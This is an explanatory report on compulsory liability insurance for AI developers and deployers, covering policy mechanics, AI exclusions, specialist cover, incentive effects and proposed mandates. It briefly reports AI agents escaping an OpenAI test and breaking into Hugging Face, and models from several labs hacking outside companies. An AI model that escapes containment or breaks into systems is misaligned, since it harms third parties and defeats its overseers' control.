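# Compulsory insurance for AI systems: who must be covered, and how a policy identifies the system and its versions

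## What is compulsory insurance, and what AI cover can be bought today?

Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold a minimum amount of insurance against harm to other people. Car owners in nearly every American state have this duty. Several scholars now propose a similar one for artificial intelligence. A company that trains an advanced AI system (a developer), or one that uses such a system in a product or a workflow (a deployer), would have to insure against the damage the system might do to others. The proposal depends on insurers selling this cover, which they only partly do as of late 2026.

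### How a liability policy works

Suppose a firm sells dishwashers and runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about installing them. The firm pays an insurer a premium of $20,000 for a 2026 liability policy. The insurer promises to pay damages that the firm owes to other people, up to a limit of $1 million, after the firm has paid the first $50,000 (the deductible). In November the chatbot gives a customer wrong instructions for connecting a hose, and the leak ruins the apartment below. A court orders the firm to pay the neighbor $400,000, of which the firm pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $350,000. Insurers call this third-party cover because the money goes to someone outside the contract. If the award had been $1.6 million, the insurer would have paid only $1 million, and the firm would have owed another $550,000 on top of its deductible. If the firm could not pay its share,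 the neighbor would not receive the full award.

The rate on line is the premium divided by the limit, 2 percent here, and it lets insurers compare the prices of policies. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy's coverage. If the dishwasher firm's policy excluded harm from AI-generated text, the insurer would owe nothing for the flooded apartment, however high the limit.

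The insurer seldom keeps all of the risk. It pays a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to take a share of its losses. The total that insurers and reinsurers will together commit to one kind of risk is called capacity. A very large firm can also set up its own insurance company, called a captive, and pay premiums to it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for part of their cyber and platform liability since the 2010s. If a captive passes some of the risk on to reinsurers, it brings in outside money. Otherwise it holds only the parent's money, and a victim's chance of being paid depends on how much the parent put in.

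Policies also differ in what has to happen during the policy year. Suppose the neighbor sues only in 2028. Under an occurrence policy, which firms usually buy for injury and property damage, the 2026 insurer pays because the damage happened in 2026. Under a claims-made policy, common for professional mistakes and cyber losses, the 2028 insurer pays because the claim arrived in 2028, but only if the firm still has a policy that covers events from 2026. Claims-made cover is therefore less reliable for victims. If the firm has closed by 2028, or its insurer added an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, there may be no cover for a leak that the 2026 policy would have paid for if the neighbor had sued at once. A law that required "insurance" without saying which kind would still allow victims to lose cover in this way.

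Nothing yet requires anyone to buy AI cover. A reckless firm may go uninsured, even though its victims are the most likely to need an insurer. Under a compulsory scheme, the law sets a minimum limit, says who must hold it and usually requires proof. Massachusetts did this for cars in 1927, and CSIS reports that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Tanker owners face a similar requirement, since nearly all major oil-shipping facilities turn away ships without protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used that rule against Iran by cutting off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and the country's exports fell sharply. When cover is a condition of operating, an insurer's refusal to sell it works like a ban. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has urged governments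 to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, on the model of nuclear power, which would make insurers' decisions about what to refuse very important.

### Silent cover, and the exclusions that would end it

Most businesses that use AI already have some insurance for it without having asked. Their policy wording predates generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), and a general liability policy for injury and property damage does not usually distinguish a chatbot's mistake from an employee's. Insurers call this cover "silent" because the policy neither explicitly grants nor excludes it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026.

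If a policy doesn't mention AI, there is plenty of room to dispute whether it covers losses caused by AI. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The victim of such an attack is fairly likely to be covered, because a typical cyber policy pays for unauthorized access to the victim's systems whoever or whatever was responsible. Cover is less certain for the agents' operator, the party that a compulsory scheme would mainly exist to insure. The operator's own cyber policy will not automatically pay for attacks on others. Its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the company, and an agent going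 rogue may not by itself prove one. Its general liability policy may pay, depending on the legal ground of the claim.

How a policy counts losses can also decide a claim. Stewarts observes that thousands of actions by an AI agent might make up one event or many. If the dishwasher firm's chatbot gave the same bad advice to 1,000 customers, at a cost of $10,000 each, the total loss would be $10 million. If that counts as one event, the firm bears a single deductible and the insurer pays the full $1 million limit. If it counts as 1,000 events, each loss falls below the $50,000 deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

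Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to policies that previously did not mention AI. Many American insurers take their standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, and ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. An article in National Law Review lists three forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation and certain privacy claims) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury and keeps the cover for physical harm, according to *The coverage gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed operations, which cover harm from goods already sold or jobs already finished.

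The dishwasher firm would still have cover for the flooded apartment if its policy included CG 40 48, but probably not if it included CG 40 47. Under CG 40 47, the insurer might not have to show that the chatbot was the only cause, because "arising out of" often requires a looser connection than business people expect. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. CSIS points out that this wording would let the insurer invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely asserted that AI was involved.

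Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers file their wording state by state, so one company can account for dozens of the filings in this total. The average is about 48 per state, which is consistent with CSIS's count of more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites an April 23, 2026, report by the technology news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests.

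Approval permits an insurer to use the wording but does not require it to. AIG has approval and says it has no current plans to use the wording. The Bloomberg Law article calls the rollout limited so far, and Stewarts finds that exclusions that would hurt a victim in Hugging Face's position are not yet common in cyber policies.

CSIS supports a more pessimistic reading with a table that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, adapted from earlier work by Aon. The table sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". Many of these exclusions must be there because different policies cover different risks, and nobody expects an employment policy to pay for a data breach. The table does show cover where a buyer would look first, with injury and property damage covered under product and general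 liability, privacy breaches under cyber, and discriminatory hiring under employment practices.

CSIS thinks AI exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. But Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, could help keep exclusions from becoming normal. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such exclusions.

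### What specialist insurers sell

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, which the industry calls affirmative cover. By CSIS's count, CFC added such cover to seven product lines in June 2026. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC launched it within its intellectual property policy in September, following a move by its competitor Beazley. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

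Small firms also have some choice. Munich Re's division HSB launched an AI liability product for them in March 2026. According to *The coverage gap*, the claims HSB anticipates include water damage caused by a chatbot's guide to installing an appliance, much like the dishwasher case. The insurer QBE offers to cover fines under the European Union's AI Act if the policyholder can show compliance with the Act's governance rules. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is meant to pay when an agent exceeds its authority or skips a required approval, and to cover the misdirected transactions, data leaks or runaway usage charges that may follow.

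Insurers will write AI policies when they can define the risk narrowly enough, sometimes by covering a single model listed in the policy. The limits are small, though they could be enough for a business such as a dishwasher seller. CSIS puts the highest limits among these products at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder, and a Munich Re spokesman gave $50 million as the maximum for its policy on model errors.

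### Cover for the largest developers

Frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable models, need far more cover. OpenAI has secured "up to $300 million" for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. The figure comes from people familiar with the policy and is now more than a year old. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover and 30 times the largest specialist limit. According to CSIS, the money is coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet; *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) says only that insurance did not pay the full amount.

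Anthropic warned investors about the limits of its insurance when it registered to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that, after a catastrophic incident, any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to insure the exposure. An article on the offering in National Law Review quotes Anthropic as calling the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and reports that the company may be unable to get some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* reports that the policies Anthropic holds now "may not provide sufficient coverage".

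Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves, since shareholders have a weaker case over a danger disclosed before they bought. Saying that something "may" happen also doesn't estimate how likely it is. The more specific disclosures deserve more weight. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses, however large) and that its directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives against personal claims, is getting more expensive.

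Nobody knows how large the exposure is. Hindustan Times reports that insurers specializing in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars, if not the hundreds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the same reporter that these companies would willingly buy billions in cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both claims come from people who sell AI insurance, though recent events give them some support. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as each disclosing between July and September 2026 that its models had hacked into at least one outside company. But break-ins at a handful of companies fall far short of a $100 billion loss, so the higher estimates must depend on much worse incidents or a long run of lost lawsuits.

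For anything short of that, a frontier developer may be better able to pay than its insurers. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The amount raised is more than 1,600 times the highest specialist limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored using captive insurers.

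Businesses that buy from AI developers are in a weaker position. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and says that other developers offer comparable terms. Developers do indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims for injury, defamation or discrimination. A small deployer can therefore owe a victim far more than it could recover from the developer, and insurers can use the new ISO forms to reduce the cover in its own general liability policy.

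Specialist cover might pay for only a small part of a large loss, and frontier developers seem to buy it partly for show. Hindustan Times reports that it helps to reassure nervous regulators and investors, because it shows that an outside party has assessed the risk and put money behind its judgment. The assessment often includes simulations of how frequently the system makes errors, which amounts to an audit. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring outside testing of AI models by government agencies or bodies they license, Ortutay reports.

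## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers more careful?

An insurance mandate makes it more likely that victims are paid after an accident. It may also prevent some accidents, because an insurer then loses money when the developer is careless. The claim about prevention is more contested, and the argument for it usually starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it has.

### Why a developer might skip a worthwhile precaution

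Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the chance. That would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, for a net gain to society of $400 million. But the developer is worth only $50 billion, and bankruptcy would free it from whatever it owed beyond that. Halving the chance of losing $50 billion is worth only $25 million a year to the owners, so they would not spend $100 million on the precaution.

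Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might award. The threat of those damages does not fully deter such a firm. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in 1986, and compulsory insurance is one of the standard remedies. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure itself against damages it would never have to pay.

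Compulsory insurance works well for small firms. Suppose a startup is worth $500 million and its system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $2.5 billion of harm. A $5 million precaution would halve that chance, but would save the owners only $2.5 million a year in expected losses. If the law required the startup to carry a $2 billion policy, and the insurer priced it accurately, the precaution would also cut the premium by $10 million a year, giving the startup good reason to pay for it.

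The same policy barely changes the incentives of the $50 billion developer. An accurate premium against the $1 trillion catastrophe would be $2 million a year, and the precaution would cut it to $1 million. This raises the developer's total saving from the precaution from $25 million to $26 million. The precaution would be worth buying only if $200 billion were at stake, so the policy would have to add $150 billion of cover to the developer's own $50 billion. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company.

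Cristian Trout has an interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He says the company did not fund his research. He asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the main developers. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, thought several startups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has since raised four times that amount in its share offering.

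The judgment-proof argument doesn't apply well to the largest developers. They probably couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but insurers couldn't either. For losses small enough to insure, the developers mostly have the money themselves. Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with these firms' incentives. He says this surprised him, since it somewhat contradicts his earlier work.

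The simple calculation also leaves out what owners lose besides the firm's current assets. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits if the firm goes bankrupt. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may then take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than the judgment-proof argument predicts. Trout suspects that many AI startups mainly fear running out of money, because falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but I doubt many readers would be confident of the opposite.

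Trout gives other reasons for developers to neglect rare disasters. They are racing for a market that could be enormous, and a safeguard against an unlikely catastrophe attracts few customers. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can often copy the results. A single bad accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power, yet each firm would prefer that others pay to prevent it. Founders also tend to be optimists. As evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. The survey records researchers' opinions about the field, which are weaker evidence than a measurement of how careful any company is.

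A higher limit does not by itself solve any of these problems. For large developers, the case for a mandate therefore has to rest on insurers inspecting firms, setting conditions and charging risky firms more. It also depends on liability law, since an insurer pays only what its policyholder owes. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law excused developers from paying for a kind of harm, their insurers would have no reason to prevent it.

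### When insurance makes firms less careful

Insurance can also weaken a firm's reasons to be careful, an effect called moral hazard. Suppose the dishwasher firm, with its $50,000 deductible, faces a 4 percent chance each year that its chatbot causes a $400,000 flood, and a $5,000 review of the chatbot's instructions would halve that chance. Without insurance, the review would save the firm $8,000 a year in expected damages, so the firm would pay for it. With insurance, the review would save the firm only $1,000, because the insurer bears most of the loss, so the firm would skip it.

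The insurer can fix this by offering the firm a discount. The review would save the insurer $7,000 a year in expected claims, so a $5,000 discount would still leave it $2,000 better off. But it has to check that the firm did the review. If checking costs more than $2,000, the discount isn't worth offering, and the insurance has made a flood more likely.

Trout's model generalizes this. It starts with how careful firms would be without insurance, which is often not careful enough. Insurance then reduces their care through moral hazard and increases it through the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Harm falls only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so the model can indicate where insurance is likely to help but not by how much.

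It suggests that insurers can do little to improve safety where customers already avoid unsafe products. A developer whose chatbot often invents facts will lose business whether or not the developer is insured. Trout expects much more benefit from covering rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, since customers put less pressure on developers to prevent them.

Insurers can prevent losses by making the policyholder bear part of each loss, inspecting its operations, requiring safeguards or refusing to cover it. Some also pay for safety research, as American car insurers do by funding an institute that crash-tests vehicles. Insurers try harder when they could lose more, and insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

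Competition can undermine these efforts. An insurer with a $2 billion policy on the $50 billion developer would save only $1 million a year from the $100 million precaution. If it insisted on the precaution, the developer could switch to a less demanding insurer. This is one reason Trout favors a single specialized insurer for frontier developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A mutual would have its own weakness, because the developers who owned it would also pay for the precautions it required. Trout hopes they would police one another anyway to protect the industry's reputation.

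### What the evidence from other industries shows

The clearest figure Trout reports comes from a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer when monitored. This suggests monitoring can help, but the drivers volunteered, and a mandate would also cover firms that don't want to be monitored. Trout also cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, so the benefit seems to come from monitoring rather than from insurance itself.

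Some studies of pollution insurance find that it made firms less careful about small, frequent releases, while others find at most a weak improvement. But Trout reads the research as showing that insurance reduced harm from rare, serious accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. His model predicts this pattern. However, an oil spill is easier to define, detect and trace to a company than many of the harms AI might cause.

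Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a few large firms with a small chance of disaster. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers power plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A separate mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry body that also inspects them. But American Nuclear Insurers was already covering operators before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the mutual and the industry body were created after it.

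*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a shorter article by Trout, says that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But government regulators were also inspecting the plants throughout and could revoke their licenses, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to insurers. The nuclear case does at least show that insurers will hire experts and inspect closely when they have a few very large policies at stake.

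### The warning from cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and data breaches is a less hopeful precedent. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance-law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity-policy scholar Josephine Wolff describe a meeting that the Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to work out how to expand this market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, then give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers rewrote policies every year, so they could also adapt faster than regulators. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to make computers more secure.

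One obstacle was a lack of data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and had good reasons to hide them. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict future ones well. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), a companion article by Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

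Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied mainly on long questionnaires, which can miss details. For example, a company may truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A closer inspection would cost money and annoy customers, who could go elsewhere. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Companies had little financial reason to improve their security because their premiums would stay about the same.

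Even insurers' own claims data did not reliably show which defenses worked. The lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes stop investigators from recording what went wrong, because victims of the breach could use those records in court. This reduces the company's liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent. Finally, many companies depend on the same software and cloud services, so a single failure could produce claims on many policies at once. Insurers, who call this accumulation, responded by excluding some catastrophes and limiting how much cover they sold.

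Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI, because companies seldom have to report AI incidents, systems change quickly, much of the economy relies on a few developers' models, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They think insurers could probably model self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count, and note that some insurers already guarantee the performance of AI tools with narrow uses. For most other risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

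Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to solve the information problem. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on several defenses to require, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But CSIS says that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification infrastructure, so insurers now cannot see which AI models their customers run or whether customers have the controls they claim.

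Trout adds that testing an AI system is cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor, because experts can attack a live model to see how it fails. Such tests would give insurers information before any losses occur, but insurers would still have to be willing to pay for them and to turn away customers who did badly. Insurers of ordinary businesses may not bother. Thorough testing is much more plausible with a few frontier developers and very large policies, so cyber insurance is a weaker precedent there.

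Trout also argues that crude pricing can do some good. If premiums rise with the scale of deployment, developers have a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer can't tell which of them is safer. This effect may be small. He expects insurers to ask for around 10 percent of the policy limit or more, which is $200 million a year for a $2 billion policy. That is about 0.25 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share offering, and Trout thinks the major developers could afford such premiums.

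A $200 million premium could still have a large effect on how careful developers are if it depended on safety. If the insurer halved the premium in return for the $100 million precaution, the $50 billion developer would save $100 million on top of the $25 million it already stood to gain. The total of $125 million would exceed the cost of the precaution, so the developer would have reason to take it. If the insurer set the premium by revenue alone, the developer would get no discount for the precaution and would skip it. The effect of compulsory insurance on developers' care therefore depends heavily on whether Schwarcz and Wolff are right about how insurers will set prices.

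In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, and note that cyber cover grew from tiny beginnings into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That growth is a good reason to expect AI insurance to become available, but it doesn't settle whether insurance would make developers more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that the cyber market grew, but complain that it did so without making its customers much safer.

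The two sides largely agree about the problem of lawyers hiding evidence. Trout wants developers to disclose more and, for certain catastrophes, to be liable even when nobody can prove negligence. A company would then gain less from concealing its mistakes, and its insurer would have more reason to prevent them.

### Insurers or hired verifiers?

Some scholars would use private inspectors, usually called independent verification organizations, without requiring insurance. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes two such proposals. Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" would make developers pay government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball's "private governance" is similar, and he compares it to the supervision of banks. In both, the inspectors would compete for business and could update their standards faster than legislators can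 rewrite a law.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a favorable rating. Governments could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but they would need enough expertise to recognize leniency, and the proposals exist because governments lack it.

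Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that certifies the safety of electrical goods. People trust its tests even though manufacturers pay for them. Weil answers that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they would have to pay if it was wrong. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today because their customers are usually the people at risk and want safe products. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers harms someone who never bought it, so customers put less pressure on its developer to make it safe.

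Weil would therefore put an insurer in the verifier's role. The insurer could hire the same experts, or even the same verification firm, but the experts would answer to a company that loses money if they are too lenient. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models are safe.

But developers would choose and pay their insurers too, and Schwarcz and Wolff describe cyber insurers being lenient with customers to avoid losing them. Weil answers that an insurer who charges too little will lose money on claims. That is persuasive for harms that happen fairly often, but much less so for a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. An insurer that ignored this risk completely would have about a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a claim for it. Even if the catastrophe happened, the insurer would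 lose no more than its own capital, so it would be judgment-proof as well.

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums miss. He also expects some protection against worse disasters, because stronger containment and closer monitoring would help against those as well as ordinary break-ins. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, because it involved failures of containment that could also matter in a catastrophe. Containment would help less if a model gave a customer instructions for a biological weapon, because the model could do that without escaping.

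Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in verifiers than in compulsory insurance. Weil wrote on July 29, 2026, that SB 813, a California bill on verifiers, had failed, but it later became law. Two online records of California legislation, CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), list it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, and GovBuddy dates the governor's approval to September 9. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the law creates a voluntary framework for independent assessments and takes effect on January 1.

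The governor also signed AB 1405 the same day, which CIO Dive reports will create a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Such standards might reduce the conflict of interest that worries Weil, but an independent auditor doesn't necessarily lose money when a system it approved causes harm. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House in July, would go further than California by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil proposes amending it to tie the verifiers' assessments to insurance.

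## Who would have to be insured, for which harms and for how much?

A law making AI insurance compulsory would have to specify which firms must buy it, which harms it must cover, the minimum limit, which exclusions insurers may not use and which insurers' policies count. Existing proposals differ widely on these points. The European Parliament once asked for cover of about €2 million per accident, while Trout's preferred mandate would require roughly a thousand times as much from a few developers.

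### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout sketches two mandates and expects the first to achieve little. That mandate would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms, including many small and frequent ones. Insurers could add many exclusions, and a policy from even a weak insurer would count. Both the dishwasher firm and OpenAI would need a policy. At the 2 percent rate the dishwasher firm pays now, a $100 million limit would cost it $2 million a year, so a workable version would need lower limits for small businesses.

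Trout thinks several insurers would compete to sell this cover. Many would exclude AI from their general policies and cover it separately, which would at least make it clearer to businesses what they had bought. But with thousands of small policies, an insurer could wait to see what claims came in. If the law didn't require insurers to be financially strong, weak insurers could also undercut sound ones.

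Insurers would give catastrophes very little attention. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and Trout expects insurers to keep such exclusions wherever the law allows. Even if the law prohibited these exclusions, a $100 million limit probably wouldn't lead anyone to set up a specialized insurer. An industry insider told Trout that the work might land on "someone's already crowded desk".

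His second mandate would apply only to a few frontier developers and specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude infrastructure failures, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or the combined effects of many AI agents. The insurer would need a rating of about A or higher from AM Best, which grades insurers' financial strength. A pure captive, which insures only its parent company, would not qualify.

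A $2 billion limit is nearly seven times OpenAI's reported cover. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. The mandate would then halt frontier development unless someone created a new source of cover. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual and, if they didn't, make existing insurers cover them jointly at a higher price.

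The narrow mandate would leave out nearly every loss AI has caused so far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading labs involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The required policy would not have paid for the flooded apartment or for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

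Trout accepts this gap because he found almost no sign that the market was failing to insure small accidents. In 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect, brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most or all of the AI harms seen up to then. But if those exclusions become normal, many victims of ordinary accidents could lose this protection, and the narrow mandate would not help them.

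### What counts as a catastrophe

A narrow mandate also needs a workable definition of a catastrophe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes insuring "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might include the Hugging Face break-in, even though the damage was limited. Counting near misses gives an insurer a reason to worry about smaller incidents, but lawyers could argue for years over whether an incident "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses.

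Numerical thresholds are easier to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model liability bill from an American advocacy group, sets them at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also count. An insurance mandate could use these thresholds, but victims of an accident causing $900 million in property damage might then have no insured developer to sue.

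The Institute would measure harm per event or over any 12-month period, which lets smaller losses add up to the threshold but creates a problem for insurers. Suppose one model causes $300 million of property damage in each of March, June, September and December. No single loss reaches the threshold, but the total of $1.2 billion does. An insurer whose policy used this definition would not know until December whether it owed anything for March.

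### Wider duties, and the European version

Weil would also put the duty on developers but include smaller disasters. His mandate would cover whatever harms private insurers can afford to pay for, which would probably include ordinary break-ins by AI agents. The government could vary the minimum limit with the circumstances. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes a talk by Weil, says his requirement would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model could break into secure networks would need more cover than one whose model could not.

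Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested requiring insurance for training advanced systems as well as deploying them. A duty to insure that began only when a model went on sale might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which started in a test.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes dividing losses by size. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare catastrophes. The duty to insure again falls on developers, but the scheme also covers routine losses that Trout's narrow mandate leaves out.

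The oldest and most detailed legal text is a regulation that the European Parliament (2020) drafted for "high-risk" AI systems, which act autonomously and could cause serious harm in ways people could not reasonably expect. An annex would list all of these systems, and the European Commission would review the list at least every six months. Article 4 would make operators of listed systems strictly liable, so victims could claim without proving carelessness. The operators would have to insure against this liability.

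Article 5 would cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses. The caps apply to each operation of a system, however many people are harmed. If a self-driving bus crashed and injured ten passengers who would each otherwise receive €500,000, their claims would total €5 million, so each would get only €200,000. A cap this low makes the risk easy to insure because the victims bear much of the loss.

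The draft would also give people up to 30 years to sue over an injury. An operator with a claims-made policy would have to keep renewing it for decades to protect injured people, yet Article 4 does not specify which kind of policy operators need. Operators of systems not on the list would not need insurance and could escape liability by proving they were not at fault.

| Design | Who must insure | Harms | Minimum limit | Barred exclusions | Insurers that qualify |
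|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, broad | Many developers and deployers | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | About $100 million | Few or none | Any, including captives |
| Trout, narrow | A few frontier developers | Specific catastrophes | About $2 billion or more | Infrastructure failure; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; combined effects of agents | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |
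| Weil | Frontier developers | Harms that private insurers can afford | Government decides | No list given | Solvent insurers that disclose their risk assessments |
| European Parliament | Operators of high-risk systems | Injury, property damage and certain economic losses | Enough to meet the caps of €2 million and €1 million | No list given | Existing compulsory policies and company insurance funds can also count |

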